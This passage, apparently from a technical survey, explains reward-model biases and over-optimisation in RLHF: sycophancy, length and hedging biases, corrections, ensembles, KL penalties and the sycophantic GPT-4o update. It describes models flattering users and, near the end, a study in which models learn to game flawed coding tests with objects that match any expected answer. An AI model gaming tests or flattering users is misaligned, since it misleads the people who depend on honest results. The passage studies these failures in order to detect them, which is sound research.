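Fein and colleagues tested whether newer reward models still favour answers that the user suggests. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest, which rules out the possibility that it simply couldn't identify the correct answer. They then added a line such as "I think the answer is …" to the user's message. When the suggested answer was wrong, the models scored it highest in 24% to 63% of cases.

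Some of this may be general sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. When the user suggested the correct answer, DeBERTa scored it highest only 60% of the time, although it had scored all of those answers highest without the suggestion. It scored wrong suggestions highest about as often. AllenAI's model is a clearer case of sycophancy, since it scored the suggested answer highest for 99.6% of correct suggestions and 58% of wrong ones.

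### Familiar writing styles

To test whether reward models favour particular language models' styles, the researchers took 4,800 answers to real users' prompts. They calculated how probable each answer was under one language model compared with its typical probability under nine others. A high value means the text is unusually natural for that model. They repeated this for all ten language models and compared the values with the reward models' scores.

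The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value. The strongest, between the small Skywork model's scores and how natural the text was for Qwen2.5-7B, was 0.37, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation in score ranks.

Style may not explain all of this. Scores from all five reward models rose with how natural the text was for Qwen2.5-7B, possibly because this language model assigns good answers a higher probability than the others do. The study didn't hold answer quality constant, so it can't rule this out. The reward models didn't consistently favour text that was natural for the language model they started from, with correlations of 0.19 for Skywork's Llama model and −0.05 for its smallest Qwen model.

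### Removing a direction from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues' repair changes the hidden state h before the reward model computes its score, h · w. They average h over padded correct solutions, subtract the average over short ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents padding. They then remove that direction from each new answer's hidden state before scoring it:

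h′ = h − α(p · h)p.

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component of h along p. Suppose the hidden state h has two entries, one for quality and one for length, each with a weight of 1. Answer A has h = (2.0, 0.2) and scores 2.2, while C has h = (0.5, 2.0) and scores 2.5. If p = (0, 1), removing it lowers A's score to 2.0 and C's to 0.5. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, and p may overlap with directions that carry information about quality.

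| Reward model | Picks the long correct answer, before | After | Hedging penalty, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% | 46.6% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 56.2% | 75.5% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 67.5% | 75.9% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 71.0% | 81.4% | 23.1 | 1.8 |

The repair nearly removed the hedging penalty and narrowed the length gap in every model, although the change for Skywork's Llama model was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to chance, so its apparent skill on padded solutions had come from length. Position bias shrank in some models and hardly changed in others.

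Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when the length, position and hedging directions were all removed. Fein and colleagues describe this as no significant loss, but their test allowed a drop of up to 5 points, which is as large as the gap among the leading reward models.

The strength α also needs tuning. On the stated-confidence test, setting α to 1 raised the correlation for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered it for the Llama model from 0.35 to 0.13. At α = 1.5, both correlations fell to about zero.

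The repair failed for sycophancy. On the mixed reasoning tasks, it cut the larger Qwen model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions that the model otherwise got wrong, its agreement with correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics, AllenAI's model became more likely to agree with wrong suggestions (from 75.6% to 88.7%) and less likely to agree with correct ones (from 96.3% to 27.6%).

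The models' hidden states may explain this. A linear classifier could separate padded from short answers almost perfectly in the four newer models, but its results ranged from chance to moderately good at separating agreement with a correct suggestion from agreement with a wrong one. If both kinds of agreement lie along much the same direction, removing that direction removes useful agreement as well as harmful agreement. To tell them apart, a reward model has to check whether the user's claim is correct.

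### The goblin reward

A reward can favour features that aren't on any list of known biases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. By GPT-5.4, the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

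OpenAI used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning. Its staff later compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher. This is the share of datasets, not of individual comparisons. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the reward came from a fitted reward model or a prompted judge.

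OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI also found many creature words in the example answers it used for the supervised training of GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which the reward makes these words more common, some of the outputs containing them become training examples, and the next model uses them more readily. OpenAI doesn't report a training run without the Nerdy reward, so the evidence for this explanation is the timing and pattern of the mentions.

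OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and its use of those words rose again even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress them. Correcting a reward therefore doesn't undo its effects once outputs from a model trained with it have entered other training data.

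### Preferences from the base model

Some of a reward model's preferences may come from the language model it was built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model had scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one had scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

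The new study used 54 versions of the question and 263 words that psychologists had sorted into *agency* words, which concern individual achievement (such as "success"), and *communion* words, which concern relationships (such as "friends"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. This pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

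The same difference appeared in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama assigned to these words before reward-model training, and even before instruction training. Christian and colleagues also trained reward models from different base models on identical data, and describe the inherited difference as "surprisingly durable" across sources and amounts of preference data.

One-word answers are far from ordinary use, and the study doesn't measure how often the difference changes the ranking of two full answers. It probably matters most when the labels give little guidance, as in advice about whether to take a distant job or stay near family. Removing biased pairs from the preference data wouldn't remove a preference that came from elsewhere. Developers can check for such a preference by training reward models from two base models on the same labels and reading the pairs they rank differently.

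### Remedies in the data, the training and the scores

Developers can try to remove a spurious feature at three stages:

| Stage | Remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Balance the pairs, or add pairs that differ in only one respect | Covers only the features developers think of, and can overshoot |
| Training | Learn quality and length as separate scores, then discard the length score | Can discard quality that goes with length |
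| Scoring | Subtract an estimate of the feature's effect | Depends on the answers used to make the estimate |

In the example at the start of this section, the longer answer was better in 700 of every 1,000 pairs. Discarding 400 of those 700 leaves 300 pairs in which the longer answer is better and 300 in which the shorter one is. Length then adds nothing to the fitted gap, but 40% of the data is lost. Counterfactual pairs avoid this loss. A developer can expand A to the length of C without changing its advice and label the expanded answer better than C, which trains the reward model to score the advice at equal length. The newer models penalize padded solutions, which suggests that data curation can easily go too far.

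*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two scores, or *heads*, that share one network. Training pushes one head to follow length and the other to predict preferences without following length. Developers use only the second. This works best when length and quality can vary independently. If users often need a long explanation, removing everything connected with length from the score also removes some of what they need.

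Score corrections take the least work because they can be applied to a finished reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues' *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) estimates how scores vary with length across a pool of answers and subtracts the trend. This can go wrong when the pool mixes prompts. Suppose that answers of 50 and 100 words to one prompt both score 1, and answers of 400 and 450 words to another both score 3. Length makes no difference to the score within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.28 for every 50 words. Subtracting it penalises the longer answer to each prompt. A reward model's scores can include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so the trend may not even reflect a real difference in quality.

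Fein and colleagues compared this correction with their own by having each reward model choose among 64 answers to the same prompt. Averages over the five models were as follows:

| | No correction | Length calibration | Removing a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length correlation across all prompts, general questions | 0.316 | 0.037 | not reported |
| Length correlation within a prompt, general questions | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
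| Accuracy of the chosen answer, mathematics | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Calibration nearly eliminated the correlation it was designed to remove, but not the correlation within prompts, which affects best-of-n. Removing a direction worked better within prompts, though most of its gain in mathematics came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. On the general questions, AllenAI's model chose worse answers after the direction was removed.

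### Trading one bias for another

A correction can also reduce the bias it targets and still damage the policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO for 600 steps, using Skywork's Llama reward model and subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens. They ran four random seeds at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8. The table compares λ = 0 with λ = 8.

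| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer states more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, which suggests that the penalty caused them to change.

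Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to optimisation moving from length to confidence. Hedging uses extra words, so a length penalty discourages it, and accuracy had dropped by 27.1 points with this reward model when a correct answer was hedged. But confidence rose only slightly while accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers may also have left the policy less room to work out the facts. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it used only one policy and one reward model.

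Length can also be correlated with sycophancy. The researchers collected 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic answers, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO runs.

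The researchers then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases, including a paper by Fein and colleagues that some of the researchers co-wrote. None reported enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve reported better policies but not what happened to other spurious features, and the remaining thirteen didn't measure the effect on a policy's true quality.

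### Why a fixed test set can't settle it

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the test includes the true reward of every answer. They prove this by changing only the starting policy while keeping the reward model, the correction and the test set the same.

The reward model in the proof adds up length, confidence and true quality, and the correction removes length. If the starting policy's features follow a bell curve with variance 1, removing length changes the trained policy's average for another feature by −1/β times that feature's correlation with length. With β = 1, four starting policies give four different outcomes:

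| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement, but confidence also shifts |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length helps if the policy's longer answers are mostly padding, but hurts if they are its better answers. Test answers from other models don't show which is true of this policy.

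The paper defines substitution broadly, as any change in another spurious feature with no gain in true reward. The third row therefore counts, even though the change is a fall in confidence, which users might welcome. For real experiments, the paper allows a margin for changes too small to distinguish from noise.

The paper also proves that developers can tell the four outcomes apart if they measure the policies that result from training with and without the correction. In practice, it recommends the following test:

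1. Run best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run with the original and the corrected reward.
2. Repeat this with at least two starting policies from different model families.
3. Measure true quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's instructions, and report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy at the least.
4. Report the spread of the scores before and after the correction, because a narrower spread has the same effect as a larger KL penalty.

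Best-of-n takes less compute but optimizes less strongly. With either method, the test can rule out substitution only among the features that developers measure. Nobody would have listed "goblin" as a feature to measure, and OpenAI began its search only after people had noticed odd verbal habits. Comparing word frequencies in the policy's answers before and after training would take little compute and could reveal features that nobody thought to measure.

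## What happens when a policy is optimised against the reward model

Training a policy against a reward model nearly always raises the policy's score. True reward usually rises too at first, then often levels off or falls. Raising the score beyond that point is called *over-optimisation*. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

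### Why high scores select for errors

A reward model's score is the true reward plus an error. Suppose that, across a policy's answers to one prompt, the true reward and the error follow independent normal distributions, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An answer picked at random has an average error of 0, but the highest-scoring of 16 answers has an average score of 2.50, of which 1.25 is true reward and 1.25 is error. Selecting with a perfect reward model would give an average true reward of 1.77.

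If the score is true reward plus independent noise of equal variance, selecting for a higher score raises true reward by half as much as the score. More generally, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that true reward's share of the gain is its variance divided by the variance of the score. Harder selection therefore still raises true reward, so this kind of noise can't explain why true reward eventually falls.

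Distribution shift can make the reward model's scores unreliable as the policy is optimised. The highest-scoring answers are rare under the original policy, so annotators compared few answers like them. If the reward model has learned to favour longer answers, for instance, scores can keep rising well past the point where extra length helps.

Tang and colleagues bound the reward model's average error on the policy's output by its root-mean-square error on the labelled answers times a factor for how far the policy has moved from those answers. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the reward model is exactly right on 99% of the labelled answers but gives 1 to the remaining 1%, which deserve 0. Its root-mean-square error is 0.1. If optimising the policy makes those overrated answers half of its output, the average error becomes 0.5. The factor is √(0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99), or about 5.03, so the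 bound is 0.503, very close to the actual error.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A KL penalty limits the damage only if large errors are rare enough. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with a heavy-tailed score, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy.

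For example, suppose that one answer in t³ has an error above t. A policy could copy the reference policy except that it gives answers with errors above t slightly more often:

| Error above | Frequency under the reference policy | Frequency under the new policy | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 5% | about 7.5 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.5% | about 7.5 | 0.07 |
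| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.05% | about 7.5 | 0.01 |

These policies keep the same rise in score as their KL divergence shrinks towards zero, so a larger KL penalty coefficient β doesn't rule them out. If the error is unrelated to quality, the answers are no better than before. With a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, the same rise would require a KL divergence of 28 nats.

The proof shows only that such policies exist. Training may not find them, because a policy that learns from its own samples would almost never see a one-in-a-trillion answer. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of text from a chat model looked roughly like a bell curve. A search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing dangerous either. Using the best one 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence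 by about 13 nats and the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and later reward models may behave differently.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. Over-optimisation in models with light-tailed errors must therefore come from a link between error and quality. Suppose that quality follows a bell curve, and that scores are exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for those within one standard deviation of the average. The most extreme scores then belong to middling answers with large errors, so selecting harder eventually lowers quality to the middling range. (The paper puts the limit at average quality, but better middling answers need less error to reach a high score, so the limit is the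 top of that range.)

### The gold-model experiment

Measuring true reward throughout training would take a huge number of human labels. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

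With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between methods and reward models. Roughly, a measures how fast true reward rises at first, and b measures how strongly errors reduce it. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be accurate very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

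The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2b·d, is zero. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or a KL of 6.25 nats. Best-of-n has a KL of about log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers per prompt.

| Answers per prompt | KL (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
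| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Going from 16 answers to 1,400 takes almost 90 times as much computing and raises the reward by a quarter, so most developers would stop because of the cost before over-optimisation became a problem. Strictly speaking, the KL formula gives an upper bound. For example, a policy that always gave the same answer would have a KL of zero at any n.

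Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. The true reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, it peaks at 1.8, at a KL of about 20 nats, and the whole gain is gone by about 148 nats.

These values of b aren't comparable between the two methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. A KL that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

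### Model size and amount of data

Larger reward models had smaller values of b, and for reinforcement learning the coefficient a hardly changed. A modest reduction in b can allow much more training before true reward starts to fall. In the example above, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to about 106 and raises true reward at the peak from 1.8 to 3.1.

More data also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, though the coefficients did not follow a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same data instead of one made no difference to the gold score, but one pass over four times as much data helped substantially.

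Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one didn't over-optimise sooner. It started with a higher score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither policy was capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model. The comparison also leaves out the gap between labels and what people want, because the experiment treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition.

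### Later tests of the curves

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing formula for data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and fitted reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to as many as 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. The formula fitted well (R² of 97% to 99%), for best-of-n and for directly reweighting the policy's answers, with and without label noise.

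The theory treats the task as picking the best of many draws from a normal distribution. The best of N draws lies at most about √(2·log N) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the labels can support a gain of at most about √(2·log 2M) standard deviations. Limiting the policy's KL divergence from its starting point to K separately limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the labels can't support any further gain from moving the policy.

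Raising M from 30,000 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 11%. Each doubling of the data justifies about 0.7 nats of extra KL. Aouad and colleagues derive this for policies that use KL efficiently, so it can guide how a KL limit should grow with the data but shouldn't be used directly as a setting for a reinforcement learning run.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve used for reinforcement learning to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

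A policy can also over-optimise against a rubric. In a run on medical questions in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), performance on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the rubric score used for training climbed to 72%. A similar run on science questions lost 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Not every imperfect reward model produces this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a score that is always too high by the same amount, which is wrong everywhere but ranks every answer correctly. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues, who describe cases where true reward falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the same answers that optimisation favours.

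### KL penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. The penalty changed where training ended, but at any given KL it raised only the score from the small reward model, not the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Early stopping needs an independent measure of quality. Developers can save copies of the policy during training and have people compare the copies' answers. Developers don't have to find the exact peak. In the best-of-n example, true reward is 1.20 at both 4 and 9 nats, 4% below its maximum.

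A penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation can also prevent improvement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had to set the penalty coefficient β to 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation with a single reward model, and the resulting policy was noticeably worse than it could have been.

### Ensembles and averaged weights

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained five models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. The table applies these three methods to invented scores for pasta answer A and for E, the rare answer with a true reward of −3 from the section on testing.

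| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| E | −1, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 8 | 2.4 | −1 | −2.07 |

One badly mistaken model is enough to put E first by the mean. The other two rules penalise disagreement and choose A.

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a quarter of the labels reversed, to imitate annotator disagreement. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, over-optimisation occurred with the mean but not with the two cautious rules. All three improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a KL penalty to eliminate it. A β of 0.01 was enough and had no notable effect on performance. A single model required a β 20 times as large.

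Results with human preferences are less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 had similar accuracy on held-out pairs. Yet given the same 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different ones highest more than half the time.

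That diversity made ensembles more useful. Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-n with the largest single reward models beat the starting policy's summaries in 85.3% of comparisons, as scored by a still larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% with ensembles from one pretraining run and 90% with ensembles from five runs. Few developers can afford to pretrain five large models, but building reward models from existing models of different families might give some of the same benefit.

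The ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers formatted as lists from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Training on summary preferences doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them. The members agreed on these outputs, so a penalty for disagreement did not discourage them.

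The arbitrary constant in each reward model's scores for a prompt also makes the lowest score across models meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by fitting each model with a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero.

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. Weight averaging avoids this by averaging the models' parameters into a single network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites work in which this made scores more reliable on unfamiliar answers. The models must share an architecture and normally a starting point, which limits their diversity. The merged model also provides no measure of disagreement between them. If the models differ only in a linear scoring layer, averaging their weights gives the same result as averaging their scores, and optimising against the mean score led to over-optimisation in Coste and colleagues'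 noisy test.

### Bounded and reshaped rewards

A bounded reward limits how much a policy can gain from a single overrated answer. One option is to replace the score r with its sigmoid, σ(r), which always lies between 0 and 1. Raising a score from 0 to 2 then adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 8 to 10 adds less than 0.001.

In the pasta example, the reference policy produces E one time in a thousand, and the reward model wrongly scores it 8. Because σ compresses all the scores, β has to be smaller too.

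| | Share of A | Share of E | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, β = 1 | 26% | 52% | −0.92 |
| Bounded scores, β = 0.1 | 72% | 1% | 1.64 |
| Bounded scores, β = 0.01 | 0.1% | over 99% | −2.99 |

Bounding the scores made a large difference at β = 0.1, but E still has the highest score, so a policy optimised strongly enough will favour it. Bounding doesn't help best-of-n, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

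A bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed, so it rules out the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe. They point out that bounding the reward can introduce a new error when the true reward is unbounded. A trading system whose rewards are cut off at a fixed level is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. This matters less for chat, because few answers are a thousand times better than a good one.

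### Fresh labels on the new policy's answers

Unlike these remedies, labelling the trained policy's own answers teaches the reward model that E is bad, because those answers now include the ones it overrates.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of refitting by assuming that a and b stay the same each time. Dividing a distance d into k rounds then adds b·d·log k to true reward. With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 4.5, four rounds would raise true reward from 1.8 to 4.3. Because the gain is proportional to log k, each extra round adds less than the one before.

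Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a gold model labelled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers refitted the reward model and trained the policy again. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

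Fitting each new reward model to the labels from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting each round from the original supervised policy was reliable but lost earlier progress, while continuing from the latest policy often failed to undo damage from an early round. Wolf and colleagues used small models and simulated labels that lacked the mistakes people share, so repeated labelling by people could leave more over-optimisation.

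*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes adapting the reward model between rounds using the policy's hidden states. In one example, a reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies. Hidden states can show that the policy's answers have changed, but establishing whether they got worse still requires a label.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. In a May post, the company said the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, a revised use of the model's memory of users, and a new reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had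 kept sycophancy in check. It also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the reward is a weighted average of the two signals, training starts to favour flattery once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight.

OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward, because both depended on users' immediate approval.

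The company said afterwards that it would treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to testers' impressions and let some users try updates early.

### Warning signs during training

Developers can watch for over-optimisation by sampling answers to a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals.

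| Warning sign | How to check |
|---|---|
| The reward model's score rises while quality stalls or falls | Have people or an independent judge compare saved copies of the policy |
| KL grows quickly with no gain in quality | Plot independently judged quality against KL |
| Reward models disagree more about the policy's answers | Compare rankings from reward models with different base models |
| Length, lists, apologies or stock phrases become much more common than in the labelled data | Count them in each sample and read the highest-scoring answers |
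| The policy's reasoning discusses how to satisfy the grader | Read its reasoning, and ask it whether its own answers are correct |

The independent judge shouldn't be trained on the same preference data as the reward model. In Eisenstein and colleagues' runs, a separate language model detected a drop in quality that a larger reward model trained on the same preferences partly missed. They also found that reward models agreed less about how to rank the policy's answers as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. Growing disagreement can therefore be a warning before anyone labels the new answers.

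The evidence for the last sign comes from coding tasks. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models against a test program with deliberate loopholes. One loophole let a model return an object that compared as equal to any expected answer. In the main run, the pass rate on the flawed tests reached 0.86, while the pass rate on complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and fell to 0.12.

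At each stage, Beigi and colleagues asked the model whether a solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Answers that showed an understanding of the loopholes predicted later cheating even while cheating was still rare. The researchers didn't test a learned reward model, whose weaknesses are harder to put into words than those of a faulty test. A policy can also drift towards longer or more flattering answers without mentioning the grader, so reasoning that doesn't mention it doesn't rule out over-optimisation.
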